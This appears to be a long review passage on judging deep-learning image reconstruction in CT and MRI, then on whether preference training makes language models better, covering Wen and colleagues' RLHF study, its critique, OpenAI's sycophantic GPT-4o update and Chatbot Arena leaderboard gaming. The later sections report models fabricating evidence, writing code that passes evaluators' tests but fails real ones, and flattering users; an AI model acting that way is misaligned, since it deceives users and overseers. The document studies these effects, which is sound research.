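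When the dose fell, the Norwegian radiologists missed many liver lesions they had found at the higher dose, and removing the grain with software didn't help them find any of these again. Anatomy can't fully explain this, because if it were the main obstacle, lowering the dose would have done little harm in the liver too. The results are what one would expect if the low-dose scans had recorded too little information, which denoising can't restore.

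It is less clear why denoising helped the phantom readers but not the radiologists. One possible reason is that the phantom readers saw single slices at a fixed brightness setting. A radiologist who scrolls through neighbouring slices can average out some of the noise by eye, so DLR's denoising would help less.

The phantom study's 12,000 choices were enough to establish a gain of 5 percentage points. A study with two readers and 348 lesions could easily have missed a gain of that size in patients.

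### A detectability index measured in patients

Zarei and colleagues at Duke University calculated $d'$ from patients' own scans, which avoids the problem of unrealistic phantoms. As described earlier, the usual index still rose where the radiologists' accuracy fell. The scans and readings came from Jensen's 2022 study, so this result isn't independent evidence that radiologists do worse with low-dose DLR.

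One likely reason is that the calculation measures sharpness at the boundary between skin and air, which differ by roughly 1,000 HU, while the lesions differ from the liver by only a few dozen HU.

When the researchers fitted their corrected index, their program rejected any settings that made $d'$ move in a different direction from the radiologists' accuracy. Even so, the corrected index fell by 11% for lesions over 10 mm, although accuracy for those lesions had not changed.

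### Studies from 2026

Much of the newest research still measures how the images look. In *Deep-learning based image reconstruction enables reduced dose CT pulmonary angiography*, Sender, Böttcher and colleagues (2026) claim non-inferior image quality for scans of the lung arteries, which doctors use to look for clots. In *Deep learning image reconstruction technique for improving image quality*, Chandran, Pendem and colleagues (2026) compared image-quality measures on low-dose and standard-dose head scans. In *Improving visibility of small anatomical details*, five radiologists graded scans of a chest phantom and a dried human lung, and generally scored deep-learning reconstruction higher than the older methods.

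Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a diagnostic test in *Clinical feasibility test of 60 kVp double-low-dose coronary CT angiography*. They scanned 89 patients' hearts twice, first with less radiation and contrast agent and then at routine levels, and checked whether doctors' assessments of narrowed arteries agreed between the two scans. Agreement with the routine scan is more informative than a quality score, but the routine scan can also be wrong.

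*Performance of Deep Learning Reconstruction for Detection of Early Ischemic Changes* (2026) compared readers' scores for early stroke damage on head CT scans with a reference. With deep-learning reconstruction (DLR), 67% of scores fell within one point of the reference, compared with 64% with iterative reconstruction. Three readers' scores were closer to the reference with DLR, but the average error hardly changed.

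### How far can the dose fall?

The liver studies that compared low-dose DLR with an older method at the standard dose gave these results for small lesions.

| Study | Dose cut | Lesion size | Found at standard dose, older method | Found at lower dose, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 49% | Up to 10 mm | 70% | 72% |
| *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* | 46% | Up to 10 mm | 79% | 55% |
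| *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* | 64% | Up to 10 mm | 79% | 45% |
| Jensen and colleagues | 65% | Up to 5 mm | 97% | 72% |
| Hou and colleagues | 73% | Under 5 mm | At least 94% | 78% |

The evidence against cutting the dose by about two thirds or more is strong. Research teams in three countries, using two manufacturers' software, all found that radiologists missed more small liver lesions at these doses. In two of the three studies, the radiologists rated the low-dose images as equal to or better than the standard ones, so hospitals can't rely on such ratings to tell whether a dose is too low.

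We don't yet know whether DLR can make up for halving the dose. Qiu's result is encouraging. The reported P value implies a rough 95% interval for the difference in small lesions found, from 4 percentage points worse to 8 points better, though this treats lesions in the same patient as independent. Hou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which image quality held up at half the dose but a 70% cut was too much for small metastases. The Norwegian result is discouraging, but the timing of the scans makes it less reliable on this question.

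Percentage dose reductions can mislead because studies start from different doses. Jensen's reduced dose (12.2 mGy) was higher than Qiu's standard dose (9.5 mGy). A hospital that already uses a low dose can't assume that it can safely cut another 50%.

Using DLR without lowering the dose looks much safer. None of these patient studies found that radiologists detected significantly fewer lesions with DLR than with iterative reconstruction at the same dose, and some found that they detected more. But most had only two or three readers, so the size of any benefit for radiologists in general is uncertain.

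The right dose also depends on why the patient is being scanned. Njølstad's team suggest that a lower dose may be acceptable for following stable disease, where finding larger lesions is enough. If a surgeon needs to know about every 5 mm metastasis, the studies don't justify a large dose reduction.

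## What happens when a model adds or removes plausible anatomy?

A radiologist knows to read a grainy or blurred scan with caution, but reconstruction networks can also make errors that leave a scan looking reliable. Researchers call it a hallucination when a network adds a plausible structure or removes a real one without support in the measurements, for example by drawing a blood vessel the patient doesn't have or turning a lesion into normal tissue.

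*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) shows an abdominal CT scan that a neural network enlarged from a version with a quarter of the resolution. The network turned one continuous loop of bowel into two and added a spot that looked like plaque. These errors became evident only when the image was compared with the original. Conventional errors are easier to handle because radiologists recognise the streaks caused by missing X-ray angles and can switch off a filter that seems to have smoothed a lesion too much.

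### Filling a gap in the measurements

The source of hallucinations is easy to see in MRI. The scanner measures an image's spatial frequencies one line at a time, and hardware limits how fast it can do this, so the main way to shorten a scan is to skip lines. Any pattern made up entirely of skipped frequencies is then missing from the data.

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, describe the gap with linear algebra. If $\theta$ is the list of pixel values, $H$ a matrix that represents the scanner and $n$ the noise, the measurements are

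$$g = H\theta + n$$

The null space of $H$ contains every pattern for which $H\theta = 0$, which means that the scanner can't see it. Any image splits in exactly one way into two parts,

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{meas}} + \theta_{\text{null}}$$

and the measurements contain information only about the first.

Suppose a scanner records only the sum of two neighbouring pixels, and the sum is 100. The pixels could be (50, 50), (60, 40) or (40, 60). All three have the same measured part, (50, 50), and differ only in the null part, which is (0, 0), (10, −10) or (−10, 10). A network whose training patients nearly all had a brighter left pixel will output (60, 40). If this patient's true values are (40, 60), that output reverses the edge but still matches the measured sum of 100.

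Bhadra and colleagues also include patterns that the scanner records too weakly to recover. If a pattern reaches the data at 1% of its true strength, restoring it multiplies the noise by 100. The software then has to rely on its prior, its assumptions about what images usually look like. A hand-written prior tends to fill the gap with something smooth, while a learned prior fills it with anatomy typical of the training patients. Even a large training set may lack rare abnormalities.

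One safeguard, the null-space shuttle, stops a network from changing anything the scanner measured. It provides no information about what the scanner didn't measure, and Granstedt and colleagues point out that it also prevents useful changes to the measured part, such as removing noise.

### The perception–distortion tradeoff

In 2018 Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli proved that restoration software faces a conflict between accuracy and realism. Distortion is the average error $\Delta$ between the true image $X$ and the output $\hat{X}$. Their measure of perceptual quality is a distance $d$ between the distribution of real images and the distribution of outputs. The best realism available at a given distortion $D$ is

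$$P(D) = \min \; d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X, \hat{X})] \le D$$

where the minimum covers every possible method of restoration. $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ rises, and for common choices of $d$ the curve is convex, so it is steepest near the lowest possible distortion. There, accepting slightly more distortion buys the largest gain in realism, and reducing the distortion further costs the most realism. For squared error, perfect realism at most doubles the minimum.

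The earlier example of a noisy patch with a 30% chance of containing a 10 HU lesion shows why. Showing a 3 HU shadow minimises the expected squared error, at 21, but no real patch looks like that. Software that produces realistic patches would show a full lesion in 30% of these cases and nothing in the rest, which doubles the expected squared error to 42. Out of 100 such patches, it would on average show 9 real lesions, miss 21 and add 21 false ones.

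If the data leave real doubt about a lesion, software that always produces realistic patches must sometimes draw a full-contrast lesion that isn't there or leave out one that is. But the theorem doesn't imply that the less realistic image is better for diagnosis. Suppose the chance of a lesion is 10% in half the patches and 50% in the other half. The lowest-error software shows a 1 HU shadow in the first half and a 5 HU shadow in the second, and an observer who could see the difference would have an AUC of 0.74. With the realistic images, the AUC is only 0.60, because a lesion drawn on a 10% chance looks the same as one drawn on a 50% chance. But a radiologist who couldn't tell the two shadows apart would have an AUC of 0.50 with the lowest-error images and would do better with the realistic ones.

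Perceptual quality as Blau and Michaeli define it also differs from radiologists' ratings, because radiologists may like an unnaturally smooth image that nobody would mistake for a raw scan. The conflict they describe between perceptual quality and accuracy disappears if the measurements determine the image completely.

### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

Facebook's AI laboratory and the New York University School of Medicine ran a public competition in 2020 to reconstruct brain scans from a quarter or an eighth of the usual data. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes 19 entries from eight groups. One of the three tracks used scanners from manufacturers absent from the training data. In each track, the organisers chose the three entries with the highest SSIM, and six radiologists ranked them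 on six cases.

In the 2019 competition, radiologists had judged overall image quality. This time they ranked the images by how well they depicted the pathology, with the fully sampled scan for comparison. They didn't know which team had made which image. The table gives each finalist's average SSIM, with its average rank from the radiologists in brackets (1 is best).

| Track | Highest SSIM | Second | Third |
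|---|---|---|---|
| **A quarter of the data** | 0.964 (1.36) | 0.960 (2.22) | 0.959 (1.94) |
| **An eighth of the data** | 0.952 (1.28) | 0.944 (2.28) | 0.942 (2.25) |
| **A quarter, new scanners** | 0.940 (1.11) | 0.930 (1.97) | 0.913 (2.78) |

In 16 of the 18 cases, the image with the highest SSIM also received the best average rank. This is evidence that a fidelity metric can agree with experts, even when the experts concentrate on disease. It is weaker evidence than 16 independent cases would be, because the same team came first in all three tracks and the result largely reflects one network that was better by both measures. Where SSIM differed by only 0.001 or 0.002, the radiologists ranked the images in the opposite order.

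SSIM could also penalise differences of no clinical importance. One team's images lost about 0.3 in SSIM because the air around the head was almost completely black, while the reference images had noise there.

The radiologists found hallucinations in all three tracks. One network added a false vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft, and a third added what looked like a groove in the brain's surface or a prominent vessel. In some cases, a network changed an abnormality into a normal-looking structure. These images still had high SSIM scores.

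A ranking also can't show whether the winner is good enough. Both with an eighth of the data and with the new scanners, several radiologists said they wouldn't accept any of the images. The study wasn't a diagnostic test either, because the radiologists could see the correct image. Muckley and colleagues didn't measure how often a radiologist without that image would have believed the false vessel was real.

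High ratings and new errors have appeared together in clinical scans too. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning reconstruction product, on faster brain scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the faster sequences contained new artefacts. In two patients, spots in the temporal lobes looked like disease until doctors checked other images from the same examination. Not every new artefact is a hallucination, and the evaluation changed both scanning speed and software, but a department that asked only about quality would have missed the artefacts.

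### Plausible to whom?

Granstedt and colleagues at the FDA define a hallucination as an error that is plausible to the person or program using the output. They call it impactful if it harms performance on the task and benign if it has no significant effect. A false blood vessel might fool a patient but not a neuroradiologist. It might matter to a surgeon planning a route through the brain but not to a doctor checking for a skull fracture. A benign hallucination can become impactful if someone later uses the scan for another purpose.

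Granstedt and colleagues argue that plausible errors could make a device more dangerous even if it makes fewer serious errors. Suppose a conventional method makes ten serious errors in 1,000 scans and radiologists notice eight. If a neural network makes five and they notice one, four errors get through instead of two. These numbers are invented, and Granstedt and colleagues offer only a schematic diagram. This is a reason to measure how often radiologists catch errors, but it doesn't show that they catch fewer. Granstedt and colleagues do cite a 2024 clinical report in which deep-learning reconstruction of a fast joint MRI inserted false cartilage damage.

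Bhadra and colleagues define a hallucination by the cause of the error, while the FDA researchers define it by whether the error looks plausible. An absurd structure that comes from the prior is therefore a hallucination only under Bhadra's definition. A convincing error caused by a faulty model of the scanner is a hallucination under the FDA researchers' definition, but isn't necessarily one under Bhadra's. The cause matters to an engineer trying to fix the software, while plausibility matters more to a hospital that relies on radiologists to catch the software's mistakes.

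### Checking against a complete scan

Bhadra and colleagues use their definition to make a hallucination map, which separates false structure caused by the prior from other errors. Making the map requires the true image and a detailed mathematical model of the scanner, which developers often don't have.

Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, propose a method that needs no such model. It divides the restored image into small squares and compares each one with the same square in a reference image made from complete data. For each ring $q$ of spatial frequencies, it calculates the correlation

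$$\text{FRC}(q) = \frac{\sum \hat f_1 \hat f_2^{*}}{\sqrt{\sum |\hat f_1|^2 \sum |\hat f_2|^2}}$$

where $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ are the Fourier transforms of the two squares, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and the sums run over the ring. Coarse features nearly always match, and the finest detail is mostly noise and rarely does, so the frequencies in between are the most informative. If the correlation drops below a chosen level (0.5 for CT) too early, the method flags the square. Using small squares prevents the accurate parts of an image from hiding a local error.

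Kc and colleagues defined "too early" by marking false plaques, dents and distortions on five CT images from one patient. They then tested the method on 188 images from the same patient, using quarter-resolution versions that three methods had enlarged. These results are for sharp images, a type that was not in either network's training data.

| Method | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Squares flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
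| **Ordinary interpolation** | 32.9 | 0.818 | 39.0% |
| **SRGAN (neural network)** | 33.7 | 0.860 | 6.5% |
| **SR-WGAN (newer network)** | 36.1 | 0.878 | 7.5% |

The newer network had better PSNR and SSIM than the older one but slightly more flagged squares, though Kc and colleagues note that some of the extra flags may be false alarms. The flagged errors included types the researchers hadn't marked in advance. In one, the older network turned fat into what looked like air. This could seriously mislead a radiologist, because radiologists look for even small amounts of air where there should be none.

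But ordinary interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels, had about six times as many flagged squares as SRGAN. The method therefore detects differences from the reference, whether visible blur or convincing invention, and a low score doesn't show that the remaining errors are harmless. In an MRI test, it flagged 22% of squares from a neural network and 21% from a conventional method with a hand-written prior, so hand-written priors can also fill gaps wrongly. The flagging method also missed some distorted folds of the brain.

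sFRC needs the complete scan that faster scanning is meant to avoid, which makes it a tool for testing software before use. There it can find errors that whole-image metrics miss. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, deliberately made tiny, noise-like changes to MRI data that caused networks to draw a false line, and found that PSNR, RMSE and SSIM couldn't reliably identify the affected images.

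In a reader study where radiologists can mark any part of the image, a hallucination they mistake for a lesion counts as a false mark. A forced choice about one known location would miss an invented lesion anywhere else. Kc and colleagues add that any such test covers only its chosen task, while hallucinations are varied and often unpredictable.

### What software can't know

Some limits apply to every reconstruction method. Suppose two realistic images, $x$ and $x'$, both fit the measurements to within the noise. The distance between them can't exceed the distance from $x$ to the software's output $z$ plus the distance from $z$ to $x'$. For at least one of the two possible patients, the output must therefore be wrong by at least

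$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

In the two-pixel example, (60, 40) and (40, 60) are 28 units apart, so any single answer is at least 14 units from one of them. The answer (50, 50) is 14 units from both, but it looks like neither patient.

Iagaru and colleagues define the feasible set as all realistic images that fit the measurements, and its diameter as the distance between its two most different images. They prove that software whose outputs are realistic and fit the data can't add a false detail larger than the diameter. They also prove that if such software produces only one image for each set of measurements, it will hallucinate details of up to about half the diameter for some possible patient. Better measurements or a narrower range of possible patients can remove this limit, but changing the network or its training can't.

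Iagaru and colleagues derive two checks that don't need the true image. One searches a large collection of images for two that differ but fit the same measurements. This worked on small patches of satellite photographs but failed on more than 16,500 brain slices from the fastMRI data, because even the most similar pairs had clearly different measurements.

The other check tests a particular detail. The user takes a cyst from another scan, keeps only the part the scanner can't measure, and pastes that part into the reconstruction. If the result looks like a realistic scan with a cyst, the measurements can't rule the cyst out, and the software may have missed it. If the cyst becomes unrecognisable, a real one would have left a trace in the data. The same procedure can test whether the software invented a detail already in the image.

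With an eighth of the MRI data, the researchers could add or remove blood vessels and add a cyst in the pineal gland without noticeably changing the measurements. When they fed the altered scans through a standard network, the changes disappeared from its output. A larger mass, however, left a clear trace. The check works only if the user knows how the scanner measures and thinks to test the right detail, and someone must still judge by eye what looks realistic.

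### Scans with no patient behind them

Developers also generate entire scans, mainly to train diagnostic software when real examples are scarce. These scans don't depict a real patient, so they can't misrepresent one, but they can still contain impossible anatomy, such as a retina with several optic discs, or fail to show the disease named in their labels. Researchers often test them by asking radiologists to distinguish them from real ones.

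In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*, Schuit, Parra and Besa (2025) showed three radiologists, two of them still in training, pairs of chest X-rays with one real image and one synthetic. Some of the synthetic images came from a GAN, in which one network generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Others came from RoentGen, a diffusion model that generates X-rays from text. The radiologists declined to choose in about 42% of pairs. When they did choose, they were right 50.4% of the time.

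Some differences were visible despite that average. For diffusion images that were supposed to be free of lung opacity (a hazy or white area), the radiologists were right 80% of the time, often because the image cut off part of the lungs. They must therefore have been wrong more than half the time on the other images overall, partly because the two trainees mistook pacemakers and surgical clips in real X-rays for signs of a fake.

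The same radiologists then judged whether single images showed a named abnormality.

| Images | Opacity reported, meant to be present | Opacity reported, meant to be absent | Fluid reported, meant to be present | Fluid reported, meant to be absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real** | 42% | 7% | 70% | 5% |
| **GAN** | 7% | 7% | 61% | 2% |
| **Diffusion** | 27% | 38% | 83% | 2% |

Both generators represented fluid around the lungs about as well as real X-rays did, but both failed to represent lung opacity. The radiologists reported opacity equally often in GAN images with and without the label, and more often in diffusion images without the label than in those with it. Software trained on these images would learn from opacity labels that had little to do with what the images showed. The images were only 256 pixels wide and the radiologists couldn't adjust the contrast, which probably explains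 the low figure for real opacities, but the generated images did much worse under the same conditions.

Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) got nearly the opposite result in their GazeVal study, *Eyes Tell the Truth*. Sixteen radiologists first diagnosed 30 real X-rays and 30 RoentGen images without knowing that any were synthetic. About ten days later, they judged whether each image was real. They correctly identified 86% of the real images and 74% of the synthetic ones, and their majority vote was correct for 96.7% of the 60 images. Under the normal model of detection, the individual rates correspond to choosing correctly in about 89% of side-by-side pairs, compared with 50% in Schuit and colleagues' study.

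Both studies used RoentGen, so the generator alone doesn't explain the gap. Wong and colleagues generated images that were twice as wide, from full radiology reports instead of the name of a single abnormality. They also had more radiologists, most of whom were more experienced. A radiologist had already removed the least realistic images, which should have made the remaining fakes harder to spot.

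The radiologists could usually identify the synthetic images, but their diagnoses matched the original reports for 59% of the synthetic images and 55% of the real X-rays, a difference that wasn't significant. The synthetic images seem to have shown disease about as well as the real ones.

### Scoring realism by computer

For synthetic images with no original to compare against, developers often use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A network trained on ordinary photographs converts each image into a list of features, and FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of those features in the real and generated sets:

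$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower value means the two sets are more alike. A generator that simply copied its training images would score almost perfectly.

Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics that Matter*, tested FID and many similar metrics on brain scans showing tumours or blood vessels. They altered real scans in controlled ways, generated others with three kinds of model, and ran software that outlines the tumours or vessels. Many metrics correlated poorly with the software's performance, and nearly all were insensitive to local changes such as distorted tumour boundaries. The generators also ranked differently on the metrics than on the outlining task.

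Synthetic scans have no correct outline to compare with, so Deo and colleagues trained another network to predict how accurate each outline was. Some of the disagreement could come from errors in that prediction. The metrics' insensitivity to distorted tumours is stronger evidence against them, because the researchers made those distortions themselves.

### What passing for real establishes

If radiologists can't tell synthetic scans from real ones, the scans contain no cue that those readers could use at that resolution and in the time they had. This is worth knowing before putting synthetic cases into a reader study, because readers who recognise a fake may treat it differently. But better-trained readers might still tell the scans apart, and software trained on the images might learn from cues that people overlook.

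Passing a test in which radiologists try to tell real images from fake ones doesn't establish that the fake images show the right disease. Schuit and colleagues' radiologists couldn't reliably pick out the fakes, yet the GAN's images were missing lung opacities. Failing the test isn't disqualifying either, as GazeVal suggests. Schuit and colleagues cite modest improvements in diagnostic software from adding RoentGen's images to its training data. A developer can measure the value of synthetic training scans directly by training the software with and without them and testing both versions on real patients' scans.

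Realism is even weaker evidence when a model reconstructs a particular patient's scan, because a real scan of someone else would pass any test of realism while showing the wrong person's anatomy.

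## Do language models trained on human approval get better at the task?

In a reader study of preference training, investigators would show people a language model's answers to questions with known solutions, from before and after the training, and count how often people accept right and wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a study close to this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People approved the models' outputs more often after the training, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. Other researchers have since found serious faults in how Wen's team trained the models. When they fixed the faults in one of the experiments, preference training made the model much better at its task.

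### More approval, no more right answers

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model read a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of about 34 tests.

The models were small (7 billion parameters). For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained against two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as those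 verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, never saw the same question twice, and were paid more for correct judgments.

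| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading, judgements of arguments** | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| **Reading, Chatbot Arena votes** | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| **Programming, two simplest tests** | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the rise.

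Perhaps the evaluators had only become readier to say yes. In that case they would also have approved more of the correct outputs, and the published figures allow a rough check. Approval counts outputs that are right and approved plus outputs that are wrong and approved. Errors count outputs that are right and rejected plus outputs that are wrong and approved. If the share of correct outputs stays the same,

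$$\Delta(\text{right and approved}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta\,\text{approval} - \Delta\,\text{errors}\right)$$

This comes to −4.8 points in the first row, +1.0 in the second and about zero in the third. Nearly all the additional approval therefore went to wrong outputs, so the evaluators must have become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

The evaluators kept up their effort with the trained model's output. The readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates still rose for 71% of the readers with one reward and 76% with the other, and for nine of the ten programmers.

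### How the wrong answers became convincing

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other. After training, the model argued consistently for one answer, chose passages that seemed to support it and made up more believable evidence, including statistics. Its reasoning still contained errors, but they were harder to spot.

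The programming model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program. But the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's program failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also more tangled, so evaluators had trouble following the logic and had to rely on tests. They also contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first.

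Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and tested them on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong outputs rose far less than under the other rewards. On the reading task, training did not reward good explanations, and the model's poor ones left many evaluators unsure. A developer who relied on approval might have rejected this model even though it was right more often. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better.

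The time limits were short, and evaluators with more expertise, or with an hour to work, might have caught many of the errors. Two tasks and 7-billion-parameter models are also a narrow basis for conclusions about today's systems.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise the more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the 2026 blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They had meant to build on the experiment, but when they reran the code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

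They found that the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story, much like a radiologist who grades a denoised scan without seeing the original.

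Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, a newer language model that could take in the whole text, and had it reason before answering. Training with a reward model based on general preferences then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full story but kept the other changes, the language model learned little beyond guessing. So the same kind of training that had produced persuasive wrong answers greatly improved task performance once the reward model could compare the answer with the text.

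Wen's team told them that the missing information was part of the design, because people with limited time can't check a long text either. That defence is somewhat convincing for the reward model, since many of the people whose votes train such models probably don't check sources. It is less convincing for the shortened stories, because a developer wouldn't normally ask a model about text it can't see. The original article mentions neither restriction and describes the training as standard.

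But Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators. Even if a model is right 72% of the time, its arguments for wrong answers may still be more persuasive than before training, and their experiment didn't measure that. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut off, but they didn't rerun the training. Wen's results with human evaluators still show that a model can learn to make errors people accept, but they are poor evidence of how often well-run preference training has this effect.

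### Evidence from stronger models

Most research on newer models addresses only related questions. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models agreed with more false beliefs, particularly when the user seemed sad. The training targeted warmth, not approval, so the result bears on preference training only if people reward warmth. The same review cites experiments in which readers often preferred less human-like text, so people don't always reward warmth.

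It also describes a comparison of 11 models with human advisers, in which the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

Training a model to persuade also seems to make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that where such training made models more persuasive, it tended to reduce their accuracy. The experiments involved 76,977 participants and 19 models, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). Prompts had a similar effect. In one experiment, GPT-4.5's accuracy was 56% when it was told to argue with as much information as possible, compared with 70% under other prompts.

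But persuasive models don't necessarily leave people worse informed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models persuaded participants in 83% of trials, while human persuaders did so in 65%. The researchers chose questions that participants initially answered with 50% accuracy. After the conversations, accuracy was 69% in the first trials and 61% in the last. None of these experiments compares a model before and after preference training, so they can't show whether Wen's result holds for stronger models.

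### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how this happened.

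Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly" off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

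The expert testers' impressions were more useful here than the users' approval, but vague. The testers didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so the company had no test results to check the testers' unease against.

One correct warning doesn't show that expert impressions are reliable, just as one detected tumour doesn't show that a radiologist is good. Judging their reliability would also require knowing how often OpenAI's testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, which the company doesn't report. Such doubts are best used as a reason to run a specific test. OpenAI has gone further and promised to block releases based on qualitative warnings, even when user tests look good.

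The episode is also limited evidence about task performance, because OpenAI published no figures on whether the update made answers less accurate. It is clearer evidence that short-term approval can fail to reveal a harmful change in behaviour. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has had such effects in real products. They distinguish it from training on the judgements of paid annotators, who have less reason to reward flattery aimed at someone else.

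### What a preference leaderboard measures

Chatbot Arena compares language models by side-by-side votes. A user types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one or declares a tie. By LMArena's count, the site had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models since May 2023. The operators fit the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes and rescale the results into points. A 100-point lead over another model corresponds to winning 64% of the votes that aren't ties, and a 10-point lead to winning 51.4%.

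The votes come from real requests, which fixed exams often don't resemble. But the site has no answer key, and visitors may not notice errors. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Having judges score accuracy separately from other qualities helped when the judge was a language model, but made no significant difference with crowdworkers.

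There is also evidence that users tend to vote for more capable models. In a working paper based on Arena data, the economist Elhadi Caoui estimates that improvements in model intelligence account for 61% of the average user's gain from newer models, and 71% for coding. These estimates depend on the assumptions of the paper's model of users' choices.

### Length and tone

The site's operators have tried to separate style from content. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry calculation:

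$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^{T} z\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $z$ is the list of style differences between the two answers, and $\gamma$ is how much each difference sways voters. Length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold type. After controlling for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

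*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) added emojis and emotional tone to the analysis. Length again had the largest coefficient, more than five times any other, and emojis made almost no difference. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When the analysis adjusted for style and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

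Both analyses are observational, as their writers say. A longer answer may win because it explains more, in which case controlling for length understates a real advantage. To find out, researchers would have to vary the length or tone of answers while keeping the content the same.

Automated judges may be even more biased towards long answers than people are. AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model stands in for the human voter, favoured longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates what the verdict would have been if both answers had been the same length. This correction raised the test's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

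### Submitting many versions and publishing the best

Developers could also test unreleased versions of a model on the Arena without publishing every score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Publishing only the best score exaggerates quality even if all the versions are equally good, because one of them will have been lucky. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes the best of many scores would exploit this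 noise. The intervals are about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The highest of 27 equally good versions would then score about 22 points too high on average. That is enough to pass several rivals, but it corresponds to only about three extra wins in every 100 votes.

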